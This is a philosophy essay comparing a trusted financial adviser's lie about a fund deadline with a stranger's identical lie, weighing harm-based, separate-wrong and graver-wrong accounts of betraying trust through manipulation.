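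Vigilance can concern what someone says or who is saying it. A reliable source must be competent (have genuine information) and benevolent (intend to share it with this particular audience). A person can meet both conditions on one subject and not on another. For example, you might generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". The adviser was in Joan's position because the fund was paying him, but his client didn't know about the payment and might not have thought to ask. It takes effort to work out whom to trust about what. Sperber and colleagues say that people often fall back on a general impression of someone's trustworthiness, and after ten years the client's impression of her adviser was very favourable.

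The passenger also had an impression of the man opposite, and she probably formed it before he spoke. In a 2006 experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or for as long as they liked. Trustworthiness ratings under the two conditions had a correlation of 0.73, slightly higher than for attractiveness. This doesn't show that the quick judgments were accurate. Neither woman could have counted on spotting the lie from the man's manner, because even trained people find that hard. Calling the fund company would have worked much better, but the client was presumably less likely than the passenger to do it.

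Sperber and colleagues think people stay vigilant even when they trust others. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where we trust other people not to bump into us but still pay some attention to where they are going. They also question the evidence that people believe first and check later. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught participants supposed Hopi words with sentences like "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants distracted during the signal tended to remember false sentences as true. But learning that a monishna isn't a star has little consequence for anyone. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

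This is a slight problem for the greater-harm view. The client's savings matter a great deal to her, so she might be fairly alert even with someone she trusts, and the adviser might have less of an advantage than it seems compared with a stranger.

The theory is also disputed. Kourken Michaelian questioned its basic claims, and Sperber (2013) defended it in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, arguing that listeners' vigilance is a large part of what keeps speakers honest. If so, a client who relaxes her guard gives her adviser more reason to try a lie, as well as a better chance of getting away with it. But Sperber and colleagues point out that misleading people we deal with continually can ruin our reputation with them, which the man on the train doesn't have to worry about. It is hard to say without evidence which effect is larger.

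### Trust as a reason not to take precautions

Arnon Keren's 2014 article *Trust and Belief* gives a more specific account of why the client didn't ring the fund company. Keren argues that trusting someone to do something partly means seeing yourself as having a reason not to take precautions against his failing to do it. This reason is *preemptive*, meaning that when the client accepts it, she leaves the benefits of checking out of her decision rather than weighing them against it. A client shows trust if she thinks "I don't need to ring, he's my adviser", but not if she doesn't ring because the fund company's helpline always has a long queue.

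Keren describes trust as a reason not to protect yourself, and Sperber says that trust depends on vigilance. Both can be right, because vigilance can be automatic, while precautions are steps that people decide to take. Pedestrians watch out for each other without wearing padding. The client might have noticed if her adviser had sounded odd or claimed that the fund would triple by Friday, but she would never have thought to verify an ordinary statement about a deadline.

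Keren's account suits the greater-harm view because the precaution that the client gave up would have defeated the lie. It may also suit the other side, because her adviser's years of good service were part of her reason for giving it up, and one might think that he owed her something in return. A defender of the greater-harm view can reply that this only makes him more responsible for the harm. Suppose a man convinces his neighbour that their street is safe enough to leave her door unlocked, and then walks in and takes her television. He is more to blame than a thief who happens to find the door open, but it isn't obvious that he has committed anything besides theft.

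### An example with numbers

Suppose the false deadline works on one in ten passengers and six in ten clients, and each person who signs loses £1,000. The man on the train then causes an expected loss of £100 for each passenger he tries it on, and the adviser causes an expected loss of £600 for each client.

The client also suffers harms that the passenger doesn't. She relied on her adviser to warn her of problems, so she kept too little cash in reserve and now has to borrow. After she finds out about the lie, she leaves her money in a current account for years because she can't bring herself to take anyone's advice. She also wonders how she misjudged him for so long, and starts to doubt her judgment of other people. Any monetary value assigned to that doubt would be somewhat arbitrary.

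| Invented figures | Man on the train | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the lie works | 1 in 10 | 6 in 10 |
| Loss on the fund | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Cost of having relied on him | £0 | £300 |
| Cost of later distrust | £0 | £500 |
| Cost of self-doubt | £0 | £200 |
| Total if the lie works | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Expected loss | £100 | £1,200 |

The adviser's lie now does twelve times as much expected harm. If the client never finds out, she avoids the last two costs, and the expected loss falls to £780. That is still nearly eight times the passenger's, so the greater-harm view can explain a large moral difference even when nobody discovers the lie.

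However, in the original pair of cases, both women signed and each lost £1,000. The success rates of one in ten and six in ten describe the two acts only before the women signed. Defenders of the view therefore have to say whether an act is worse because of the harm it risks or the harm it causes. If they choose the harm risked, the adviser acted worse even if the fund later doubles. The difference in success rates is irrelevant if only the harm caused matters, and the adviser's act is then worse only because of the additional harm to his client.

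Someone who says that risk matters also has to accept that a stranger can be as bad as the adviser. If the man on the train were so charming that his lie worked on six passengers in ten, he would impose the same expected loss of £600 on each of them, and the two men would differ only in the client's extra costs. A skilled swindler does seem worse than a clumsy one, so this conclusion isn't absurd.

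The greater-harm view's implications are harder to accept when trust *reduces* the expected harm. The client knows where her adviser works. Suppose his firm always refunds £900 of the £1,000 when a client complains, and that every client finds out and complains. Ignoring the extra costs, his lie then has an expected cost of £60, while the passenger, who will never see the man on the train again, still faces an expected cost of £100. On the greater-harm view, the adviser's lie is now the less serious one, but I doubt that many clients would agree.

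A defender might point out that stories about crooked advisers probably put some people off getting advice they need. This effect on others could make the adviser's act worse overall, but it doesn't obviously give the client herself a stronger complaint.

O'Neil thinks it is significant that we have a concept of betraying trust. This seems like weak evidence. We also have a concept of mugging, but few people would say that a mugger commits a third wrong beyond the threat and the theft. "Betrayal" could similarly be a useful word for wrongs that tend to do a particular kind of damage.

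### Harms that nobody feels

The harms discussed so far would all eventually affect someone's finances or state of mind. Some philosophers use a broader idea of harm. In his 1970 essay *Death*, Thomas Nagel argued that it is bad for a man if his friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, even if he never finds out and never suffers as a result. Nagel thought that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad for us, and that it is a mistake to explain the badness of betrayal by the unhappiness of discovering it.

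If Nagel is right, the adviser harmed his client even if the fund doubled and she never learned about the lie. She wanted an adviser who was on her side, and she didn't have one. The man on the train didn't set back any such interest, because the passenger never expected that of him. This idea of harm makes the greater-harm view much harder to refute with examples of harmless betrayal, since its defender can deny that the examples are harmless.

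But the view also becomes harder to tell apart from its rival, and how much harder depends largely on how one describes the client's interest. If her interest is in people not *betraying* her, we have to know that the adviser betrayed her before we can say that he harmed her in this way. The harm then can't explain why the betrayal was wrong, and someone who holds the separate-wrong view could agree with all of this.

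Perhaps the client's interest is in having an adviser who really cares about her welfare. This avoids the circle, because it doesn't mention any wrong. But people don't always owe us what it would be good for us to have. O'Neil allows that it might be bad for Andy if Sara has no affection for him, and still denies that she owes him any. The client can demand more of her adviser than Andy can of Sara because the adviser took on an obligation to look after her interests. A defender of the separate-wrong view would say he violated that same special obligation.

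The timing is also a little strange. If the adviser had been ready for years to betray his client, she had a false adviser long before he lied to her about the deadline, so the lie exploited that situation but did not create it.

Even so, the views differ in more than wording. Benefits can make up for harms. If having a disloyal adviser is one harm among others, a big enough profit on the fund would leave the client better off overall, and the part of her complaint that rests on harm should shrink or disappear. On the separate-wrong view, the profit doesn't affect whether he betrayed her.

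Another difference is that someone else can cause the same harm. Suppose the adviser was loyal until the fund's sales manager talked him into taking the commission. The manager knowingly caused the client to have a disloyal adviser, and so he set back the same interest. If harm is all that matters, he treated her about as badly as the adviser did. Yet he can't have betrayed her trust, since she has never heard of him. A defender of the harm view could say that people are generally more responsible for what they do themselves than for what they persuade others to do, and that may explain part of the difference. But the client would probably feel that she had a kind of complaint against her adviser that she didn't have against the manager, and even a broad idea of harm doesn't capture it very well.

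### Deeper access to someone's reasoning

One can also deny that trust adds a separate wrong without appealing to harm. Perhaps manipulation is wrong because it interferes with people's autonomy (roughly, their ability to run their lives by their own judgment), and a trusted person can interfere more deeply than a stranger can. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, similarly think that the threat online manipulation poses to autonomy is more serious than the money it can cost people. They define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions, by targeting and exploiting vulnerabilities in how that person decides.

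An adviser has a lot of this sort of access. He may know that his client dreads missing out and that she decides badly when she is tired. He chooses which funds she hears about. If she takes his word for something, she may rely on it without examining it much, and it may affect her other decisions for years. He is also well placed to make her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his advice, a tactic that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes in its list of examples. If she loses confidence in her judgment, she will find it harder to notice the next manipulation.

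Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) suggests why deeper access to a person's thinking might make the wrong of manipulation more serious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo denies that manipulators bypass people's reasoning. On his account, the target still tries to respond to her reasons, and the manipulator exploits that effort for his own ends. Renzo considers this a special way of using a person as a means. Someone who accepted this could add that the more a client lets her adviser shape her thinking, the more of it he can exploit.

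This gives the graver-wrong view a missing explanation. On this account, the only wrong is interference with autonomy, and the adviser interferes more. But trust matters here only because it gives the adviser access, and anyone who got the same access by other means and used it to manipulate the client would act just as wrongly. A company whose shopping website has tracked her for years might know her weaknesses better than her adviser does, although she has never trusted it with anything.

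Sarah Buss rejects the starting point. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, she argues that manipulators leave their targets able to choose, and usually depend on that ability. She also denies that autonomous people would want to be free of all manipulation, because some of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. One could reply that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen. This seems right about the false deadline, but it applies equally to the client and the passenger, since both wanted a good investment and had the same false belief about how to get one.

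That points to a problem with using autonomy to explain the original pair of cases. The adviser told his client a single lie, without drawing on anything he knew about her fears or habits, and the man on the train told another woman the same lie. The client was more likely to believe it, but once both women believed it, their reasoning had gone wrong in much the same way. The explanation works better for an adviser who steers his client subtly over many years.

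A manipulator with unusually good access can also help someone do what she has already decided to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Tonya, who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, until Irving manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Irving may have supported her autonomy overall, yet it still seems that another way would have been better. On Renzo's view, this is because Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even if his end is just for her to achieve her own. If Renzo is right, the seriousness of the wrong can't depend simply on how much autonomy the target loses.

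The main difficulty is that it seems to matter how the manipulator got his access. Suppose you give a friend a key so that he can feed your cat, and he uses it to read your diary. A burglar who picks the lock and reads the same pages intrudes just as far into your private life, and also breaks in. But you could complain to the friend, and not to the burglar, that you didn't give him the key for that. Similarly, the client let her adviser influence her decisions so that he could help her make good ones. If his conduct is worse than equally deep interference by someone who gained influence another way, that is presumably because he misused what she gave him, and it is natural to call that a betrayal.

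### Gibert's argument

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some *other* right of the target's. She calls this the Reductive View. The views above treat manipulation as a wrong that trust might aggravate, but on her view there is no such wrong to aggravate. The other rights are rights against interference, sometimes called autonomy rights. They aren't rights against losing the ability to act autonomously, so her view differs from the one in the previous section.

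Her opponents hold that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning. On one version of their view, the manipulator influences it non-rationally, and on another he makes it worse. Gibert replies with examples in which someone does make another person's reasoning worse, apparently without wronging them:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the sweaters, so that the sweaters will seem cheap by comparison and he will pay more for them.
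- A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, to win over the jury.
- A basketball player taunts an opponent about playing it safe until he starts taking foolish risks.

Gibert thinks these people's conduct isn't even pro tanto wrong, so they don't need an excuse. She says much the same about a police negotiator who gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity, since nobody would owe the hostage taker an apology afterwards.

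She then compares two tactics. In a business negotiation, it is acceptable to play to the other man's ego but wrong to bring up something private and embarrassing from his past in the hope that shame will make him bargain badly. Both tactics worsen his reasoning, so that can't be what makes the second one wrong. Gibert concludes that the second tactic must infringe some further right, and privacy is an obvious candidate. Cohen reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*. He argues that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case.

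If Gibert is right, the question is which of the client's rights the adviser infringed. He lied to her, and Gibert accepts that people have a right not to be misled, but the passenger has that right too. The client may also have a right that her adviser not steer her decisions for his own profit, which the passenger doesn't have against a man she has just met. If so, the adviser infringed both rights and the man on the train infringed only the first, but neither is a right against manipulation.

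The case is different when the manipulator doesn't lie. Suppose a friend, rather than a saleswoman, leads the customer to the suits first. The friend has agreed to help him spend as little as possible but gets a cut from the shop. The saleswoman used the same tactic and, on Gibert's view, did nothing wrong. If the friend did wrong, it must be because he owed the customer loyal help, so his only wrong was the betrayal. The same could be true of the adviser who books a meeting for the end of a long day and lets his client get flustered without telling her anything false.

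Here, surprisingly, trust adds no separate wrong because betrayal is the only wrong. This betrayal would have to be a breach of the special obligation that the friend or adviser took on. It can't be betrayal of trust in O'Neil's sense, which requires the breach of some other obligation. The view may also be hard to fit into Gibert's account, since a claim to loyal help looks more like a claim to a service than a right against interference. She could perhaps say that by agreeing to help, the friend gave the customer a right against this particular kind of interference with his shopping.

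### Replies to Gibert

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, thinks the important question is whether manipulation is wrong *by default*, meaning that it always has a feature that makes it wrong unless something outweighs that feature or exempts the act altogether. Locking someone up is wrong by default in this sense, although it is fine to lock up a hostage taker. We don't owe him an apology for locking him up or for manipulating him, because he has forfeited his right against both. So the fact that we don't owe him an apology for manipulating him doesn't show that manipulation is innocent by default.

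Parmer also disputes Gibert's judgments about her examples. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should look for a mutually satisfactory agreement instead of trying to outmanoeuvre each other. Lawyers have argued for decades about how far they may go for their clients, and the American Bar Association's rules require candour towards the court. American football penalises unsportsmanlike conduct, such as taunting, and rugby players can be penalised for faking an injury. This shows that the examples are more controversial than Gibert suggests. But a sport might also ban taunting because it makes the game unpleasant, so a rule against it is only weak evidence that it is morally wrong.

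Even if all the examples are permissible, Parmer thinks conventions can explain why. Boxers may knock each other out, but nobody infers that knocking people out is permissible by default. Similarly, people who enter a negotiation or a basketball game might give up their right against manipulation while they take part. Gibert anticipates this reply and objects that if they had done so, any manipulation should be allowed, including the attempt to shame the negotiator. Parmer answers that the negotiator has given up one right but kept others, including his right to privacy. If I invite you into my house, I can't complain that you are trespassing, but I can still complain if you break down a door.

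This answer seems correct, but it leaves the two sides closer than they might look, since both can now say that shaming the negotiator is wrong because it violates his privacy. They still disagree about whether he also had a right against manipulation that he gave up by negotiating. To settle that, we need a case where no game or market suspends the right and no other right is at stake. Suppose a man in a café queue wants the last cheese roll. He sighs and looks at the plate of the woman ahead of him, which makes her feel too greedy to take it. He hasn't lied or invaded her privacy, and she is perfectly happy with a salad. He still seems to have treated her a bit badly, which favours Parmer, though Gibert could say that he was only rude.

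Parmer also objects that people complain about manipulation all the time, and that Gibert needs to explain why they are all mistaken. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom, who isn't tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds it ad hoc to rely on such a right without a general theory of rights, and doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

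The charge seems too harsh here. Plenty of people who have never thought about manipulation believe that it is wrong to mislead others, so Gibert didn't invent the right to save her theory. She might also compare "you manipulated me" to "you cheated", which is a legitimate complaint even though cheating is wrong because it breaks a rule or agreement. Clear cases of wrongful manipulation in which nobody could identify an independent right would be a bigger problem for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same challenge and refers readers to another 2025 article by Renzo, *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, for further criticism of Gibert.

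Renzo's own account is also a reply to her, because it locates the wrong in how the manipulator uses the target's reasoning. If he is right, both the adviser and the man on the train wronged their targets by exploiting the targets' efforts to decide well, whatever other rights they infringed. Manipulation would then be a wrong in its own right, and betrayal could be a separate one, but Renzo's account doesn't show that it is.

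Parmer's appeal to conventions suggests another way to explain the difference with a single wrong. Shoppers more or less know that sales staff will try to influence them, so there may be a convention that permits mild tactics like showing the suits first. No such convention covers a friend who has agreed to help, or a financial adviser. They can behave worse than the saleswoman without committing a second wrong, because only she is exempt from the ordinary rule against manipulation. This explanation works well for mild tactics but not for the false deadline, because no convention allows the man on the train to lie about that either.

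## Imagined cases that vary trust and harm separately

The client trusts her adviser more than the passenger trusts the man on the train, and she also stands to lose more. Because both differ, all three views can explain why the adviser's lie seems worse. To choose between the views, we have to vary the harm while keeping the trust fixed, or vice versa. Each case below changes the original pair. Unless otherwise stated, the man on the train tells his passenger the same lie with the same result.

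1. *An equally good fund.* The client sells one fund to buy the adviser's, and the two perform identically. She finds out about the lie a year later.
2. *A kept secret.* She loses £1,000 on the fund but never learns that the deadline was false.
3. *A failed attempt.* Just before signing, she sees an advertisement saying that the fund is open until spring, so she doesn't buy.
4. *A saved life.* A patient keeps putting off an operation and will die without it. His doctor of ten years falsely tells him that the surgeon's last free slot is tomorrow, and he agrees. In the matching case, a stranger in the waiting room tells him this.
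5. *Hidden distrust.* The client stopped trusting her adviser two years ago but was too polite to say so. She is now as wary of him as the passenger is of the man on the train, and he fools her anyway.
6. *Equal damage.* The client loses £1,000 on the fund and another £1,000 through later bad decisions. The passenger invested more and loses £2,000 on the fund. The lie was equally likely to work on both.

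| Case | Greater-harm view | Separate-wrong view | Graver-wrong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good fund | Adviser worse, but only because discovery hurts his client more | Adviser worse, because he also betrayed her | Adviser worse, because his manipulation weighs more |
| A kept secret | Adviser worse, by less than if she found out | Adviser worse, by as much as before | Adviser worse, by as much as before |
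| A failed attempt | Adviser worse if risk counts, or if she loses faith in him | Adviser worse, since the betrayal is complete | Adviser worse, perhaps by less |
| A saved life | Doctor no worse, and possibly better | Betrayal counts against the doctor unless the justification cancels it | Doctor needs a stronger justification than the stranger |
| Hidden distrust | No difference | No betrayal of trust, but possibly disloyalty | Depends on whether trust or the relationship adds the weight |
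| Equal damage | No difference | Adviser worse | Adviser worse |

### Taking the harm away

Some harm remains in both the case of the equally good fund and the case of the kept secret. On the invented figures used earlier, the client loses £700 in the first and £1,300 in the second.

Suppose, then, that the fund is equally good and the client never finds out. To remove the risk of harm as well, suppose that both funds track the same index for the same fee, the adviser checked this beforehand, he is about to retire, and nobody else knows about the commission. On the greater-harm view, he acted no worse than a man on a train who took the same care. That seems hard to believe, because he secretly took money from the other side while his client was paying him to act for her. Courts can make a disloyal adviser give up such a commission even when the client lost nothing. A defender of the greater-harm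 view can avoid this result by counting having a disloyal adviser as a harm in itself, but that brings back the difficulties with broad ideas of harm.

Readers can judge the case of equal damage without imagining a harmless betrayal. Both women lost £2,000, and the adviser still seems worse. But readers may not treat the losses as equal, because losing confidence in one's own judgment is hard to compare with losing £1,000. Giving both women the same kind of loss would be neater, but the passenger could only be as shaken as the client if she had trusted the man on the train nearly as much, and then the cases would no longer differ in trust.

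### When the lie fails

When the client sees the advertisement, nobody has lost any money, and her adviser has only tried to manipulate her. On O'Neil's account, he has already betrayed her, assuming she trusted him not to try. If betrayal is a separate wrong, it should be just as serious when the attempt fails, even though the complaint about manipulation is weaker. On the graver-wrong view, trust makes whatever he did worse, so it should add less when he only tried.

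The client would probably move her account, and she might feel almost as betrayed as if she had signed. The passenger would be much less upset. This difference seems to support the view that manipulation by a trusted party is a separate wrong. However, the client learns as much about her adviser's character from a failed lie as from a successful one, and she may be reacting to that discovery.

The failure may not make the lie much less serious, either. Simpson (1992), in *Lying, Liars and Language*, distinguishes three degrees of success. A lie succeeds fully if it deceives the hearer about the matter in question. It succeeds to a lesser degree if she thinks the speaker is sincere but mistaken, as the client might if she assumes that her adviser misread the closing date. Even if she sees through him, he has still lied to her as long as she recognises that he was presenting himself as sincere.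 So if the lie is most of what is wrong with the adviser's conduct, much of the wrong may remain when the lie fails, and the client's trust could still make it worse.

### When trust helps the patient

If a lie would improve a frightened patient's chance of living, it is more likely to work coming from his own doctor than from a stranger, because he is more likely to believe his doctor. On the greater-harm view, the doctor's lie is therefore, if anything, better than the stranger's. In *The doctor's dilemma*, Swaminath (2008) recalls a similar lie in R. K. Narayan's story "The Doctor's Word". A doctor's critically ill friend, who trusts him totally, wants to write a will if he probably won't survive. The doctor thinks his friend has a good chance if he gets through the night, so he misleads him to keep his hopes up, and the friend lives.

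Most people would forgive this doctor, but his friend could still have a complaint. The friend wanted the truth for a particular purpose, and if he had died that night, he would have left no will because he believed his doctor. On the separate-wrong view, the doctor betrayed him for a good enough reason. O'Neil would say the doctor didn't betray him at all if the lie was justified. A defender of the greater-harm view can also accept the complaint, as a complaint about the risk to the friend's family.

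*Ravines and Sugar Pills* defends doctors who deceptively give patients placebos, on two conditions. First, the doctor must intend to serve the patient's ends rather than her own, and have good reason to believe he cares more about getting better than about having true beliefs about his treatment. Second, she must have good reason to think nothing else would work, because if there are alternatives, the deception takes away the patient's choice about which of his values to put first. The doctor who invents the surgeon's last free slot may well meet these conditions. The adviser doesn't, because he was after a commission. This suggests that trust makes deceit worse mainly when the deceiver uses it for something other than what the person trusted him for.

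*Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception* quotes a less forgiving patient, who thought that slightly better results couldn't justify undermining trust so seriously. That sounds like an objection to betrayal itself, although the benefit was much smaller than a saved life. A GP in the same interviews gave a reason that fits the greater-harm view. He didn't see how he could admit to lying about a trial and then expect patients to believe him about their children's health.

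### When there is no trust to betray

The client who secretly distrusts her adviser doesn't trust him, so he can't betray her trust, and his lie was no more likely to work on her than on the passenger. If he still seems worse than the man on the train, her trust can't be the reason. A more likely reason is that he is still her adviser, paid to look after her interests, and as far as he knows she is counting on him.

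Simpson discusses a case of Augustine's in which a man knows that his friend distrusts him. The man truthfully tells the friend that there are bandits on a road, hoping the friend will conclude that the road is safe. Similarly, an adviser who knew that his client disbelieved everything he said could get her to rush into buying a fund by telling her, truthfully, that it would stay open for months. He wouldn't have lied to her, and he couldn't have betrayed or abused trust that he knew she didn't have. But he would have manipulated her, and he would plainly have been disloyal. The special obligation he took on as her adviser may therefore explain much of what people attribute to trust.

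### Lying and misleading

Philosophers have long debated a similar pair of acts, lying to someone and misleading them without lying. Here the relationship stays fixed and the method varies. Some think lying is worse because it breaches trust, some think it does more damage to trust, and others deny that it is worse.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call lying "essentially a breach of faith". According to Lee's *Why Lying is Worse Than Trickery*, they argue that a person who asserts something gives the hearer a right to expect that he believes it. If he doesn't believe it, he violates her right and so wrongs her. Someone who tricks her into the same belief by other means never gave her that right.

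In one of their examples, Alice wants Clive to think there are no police on the road. She could tell him so, or she could say it to Bruce, who is in on the plan, knowing Clive is listening. Alice has the same aim and Clive gets the same false belief either way, but she lies to him only if she tells him directly. Simpson thinks that lying involves "a certain sort of betrayal" because the liar invokes the other person's trust, whether or not he gains it.

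This is a wrong based on trust, but it doesn't require a special relationship. The man on the train also asserted that the fund was closing, so he too breached the trust he had invited. If the adviser's breach is worse, he must have breached something more than the trust anyone invites by asserting something.

Jennifer Jackson applied a similar idea to medicine. In *Telling the truth* (1991), she argued that doctors, like everyone, have a duty not to lie, but no general duty to avoid other kinds of intentional deception, except where these would breach trust. In *On the morality of deception*, she says both that lying endangers trust more than other deceptions do and that lying to patients abuses their trust. The first objection concerns harm, some of it to other patients, while the second is that the lie wrongs the patient who hears it, even if he never stops trusting doctors.

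Bakhurst (1992), in *On lying and deceiving*, replies that lying and other intentional deception are often morally equivalent. He argues that both are wrong when they infringe a patient's autonomy or right to dignified treatment, which doctors must respect whatever the consequences. He therefore rejects Jackson's distinction without claiming that deception is wrong only because of the harm it does. By the same reasoning, the adviser and the man on the train would have committed the same kind of wrong, and trust could matter only by affecting how far each man infringed his victim's autonomy.

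Rees shares Jackson's concern about exploiting trust but thinks that misleading generally exploits more of it than lying does. Huete Rodríguez (2023), in *You shall not lie nor mislead (unless it is a need)*, describes Strudler's argument that lying exploits more. A hearer can question something a speaker only implied without ending a conversation based on trust, but normally she can't do this with a plain assertion. She gives up more control when she accepts the assertion, so a lie compromises her autonomy more. Rees and Strudler agree that exploiting greater trust is worse, which resembles the graver-wrong view, but they rank lying and misleading in opposite orders. There is no agreed way to measure how much trust an act exploits.

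Webber (2023) thinks that we should generally treat lying as worse than misleading. According to Huete Rodríguez, his reason is that a liar loses all credibility, while someone caught misleading people may still be believed when he gives a straight answer. This is an argument about harm. Huete Rodríguez doubts that people draw this distinction, since they might dismiss both as dishonest. An article in Time gives her some support. It describes a negotiation study in which people who discovered that a counterpart had deceived them with true statements judged him as negatively as if he had lied.

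The closest model for the separate-wrong view is in Barber's *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2019). He thinks a single lie can be wrong both because it is an attempt to deceive and because it is dishonest. Dishonesty in his sense includes false insinuations but not every attempt to deceive. He is replying partly to Jennifer Saul, who holds that the method of deception generally doesn't matter if the motive and outcome are the same. Barber points out that methods sometimes do matter. If he wants your rarely used bicycle, he should ask for it instead of taking it in the night, even if he would end up with it either way. But he agrees with Saul that the choice between lying and insinuating is more like the choice between a gun and a dagger, where the method doesn't matter. The adviser's critics disagree about whether exploiting an existing relationship is more like the bicycle case or the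 weapon case.

Surveys haven't settled the matter. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought it worse to give patients false information than to mislead them with true but incomplete information. Another 16% thought the reverse, and 42.5% considered the two equivalent. When asked about specific medical situations, however, many accepted partial disclosure, while very few supported outright lies.

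Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, rely on matched cases of two medical students who want to practise inserting a cannula. One patient asks his student whether she has done it before, and she lies and says yes. The other student doesn't mention that she is a student, and her patient wrongly assumes that she has experience. Both patients consent. Cox and Fritz conclude that there is no significant moral difference between lying to patients and intentionally withholding relevant information. They may be right about the students, but both patients presumably trusted the student to tell them something this important, so the cases don't show that breaches of trust are unimportant.

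### Kagan's additive fallacy

Drawing a general conclusion from one pair of cases is also risky. James Rachels imagined two men who each plan to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns his cousin, but Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him to die. Rachels judged that Smith behaved no worse than Jones and inferred that killing in itself is no worse than letting die.

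Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, rejects this inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, Rachels has to assume that if a factor matters at all, it makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. Kagan thinks this in turn assumes that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor. But factors could combine in some other way, such as by multiplication.

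Rachels's pair of cases suggests that killing is no worse than letting die, but other pairs suggest the opposite. In *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, Hill describes a man who is about to gas his cousin, a child, for an inheritance when he notices that an unrelated leak will kill the child anyway. In one version he lets the leak kill the child. In the other he repairs the leak so that he can release his own gas. The second version seems at least a bit worse, so a single pair can't settle whether killing is in general worse than letting die.

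Both sides of the dispute about trust can make this mistake. If a harmless betrayal seems no worse than a stranger's trick, it doesn't follow that betrayal never matters. Nor does it follow from the case of equal damage that the adviser committed a second wrong. If the lie to the passenger is wrong to degree 10 and the lie to the client to degree 15, betrayal may have added 5, or trust may have multiplied the wrong of manipulation by 1.5, as the graver-wrong view holds. The two cases fit both explanations equally well.

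More pairs of cases would help a little. Suppose each man sighs at the clock to hurry the woman through her paperwork, and this is wrong to degree 2 when the man on the train does it. Adding 5 makes the adviser's sigh a 7, while multiplying by 1.5 makes it a 3, which seems closer to the truth. But someone who thinks betrayal is a separate wrong needn't say it always adds the same amount. On O'Neil's account, the insult could be smaller when the breach is smaller, and then his view and the graver-wrong view might agree about all such cases.

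A tactic that isn't wrong at all between strangers would be a more informative test, because a breach of trust that only multiplies a wrong couldn't make that tactic wrong. Gibert's saleswoman, who shows the suits first, may have used such a tactic. If the friend who copies her for a cut of the sale does wrong, disloyalty seems to have added something. But a defender of the graver-wrong view can again appeal to the conventions of shopping. These would be another factor that changes the weight of manipulation, reducing it to zero for the saleswoman but not for the friend.

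Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives a reason to think that part of this dispute is only about how to assign value to the parts of a whole. He discusses the Kantian idea that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if he is vicious. This idea conflicts with the rule that the value of two facts together is always the sum of their separate values. But Brown shows that the rule is absurd. A fact combined with itself is the same fact, so its value would have to equal twice its value, and everything would be worth zero. The rule fails because it counts overlapping parts twice. Once that is corrected, one can assign values to the parts that add up to almost any verdict about the whole, including the Kantian one.

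Brown is writing about the value of propositions, not the wrongness of acts, but his corrected rule is instructive here. Let M be the proposition that the adviser manipulated his client and T the proposition that she trusted him. The value of both together is then

v(M and T) = v(M) + v(not-M or T).

The sum is correct, but its second item is the proposition that either the adviser didn't manipulate the client or she trusted him. Nobody would call that a betrayal. So the client may not have two complaints, even if the badness of the adviser's act is a sum.

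Brown argues that adding parts together matters only when at least some of them could exist on their own, as a bicycle's pedal can. Disloyalty seems to meet this condition, because an adviser can be disloyal by gossiping about a client without manipulating her. Betrayal of trust in O'Neil's sense does not, because it always requires some other breach. To decide whether such a betrayal is a second wrong, we have to ask what the client can complain about as well as how bad the act was overall.

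### Whether the reaction carries over from real betrayals

A defender of the greater-harm view can also argue that our reactions to harmless betrayals are unreliable. Real betrayals usually do damage, and people learn from those cases to condemn betrayal. They may go on condemning it out of habit, even in an imagined case where the client loses nothing. Rachels offered a similar explanation of why killing seems worse than letting die. People constantly hear about horrible killings, but the cases of letting die that they hear about tend to involve doctors with humane motives.

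Hill distinguishes debunking explanations that give an independent reason to distrust an intuition from those that merely describe a way it could be mistaken. He calls the second kind a "mere just so story" and thinks it has as little force as the observation that you might be dreaming when you seem to see your hand. He puts Rachels's explanation in this category, since the media may report killings *because* people already think they are worse. Similarly, people may dwell on betrayals because they already think betrayal is especially bad.

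The explanation has somewhat more support in the case of betrayal, because secrets do come out, and a reader who has seen this happen may not really believe that the client will never learn about the commission. The explanation would be much stronger if people who fully accepted that she lost nothing stopped thinking the adviser was worse. It has less force against the case of equal damage, which doesn't require anyone to imagine a betrayal without harm. Even there, habit might lead readers to exaggerate the client's loss.

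Readers might also be judging the man instead of the act. Someone who would cheat a client of ten years seems a worse person than someone who would cheat a stranger. Hill answers a parallel worry about killing by asking why preferring to kill would be worse than preferring to let someone die, if killing itself weren't worse. This answer is less effective here, since a defender of the greater-harm view can say that a man who will cheat a client of ten years will probably cheat anybody, so his character is worse because it is more dangerous.

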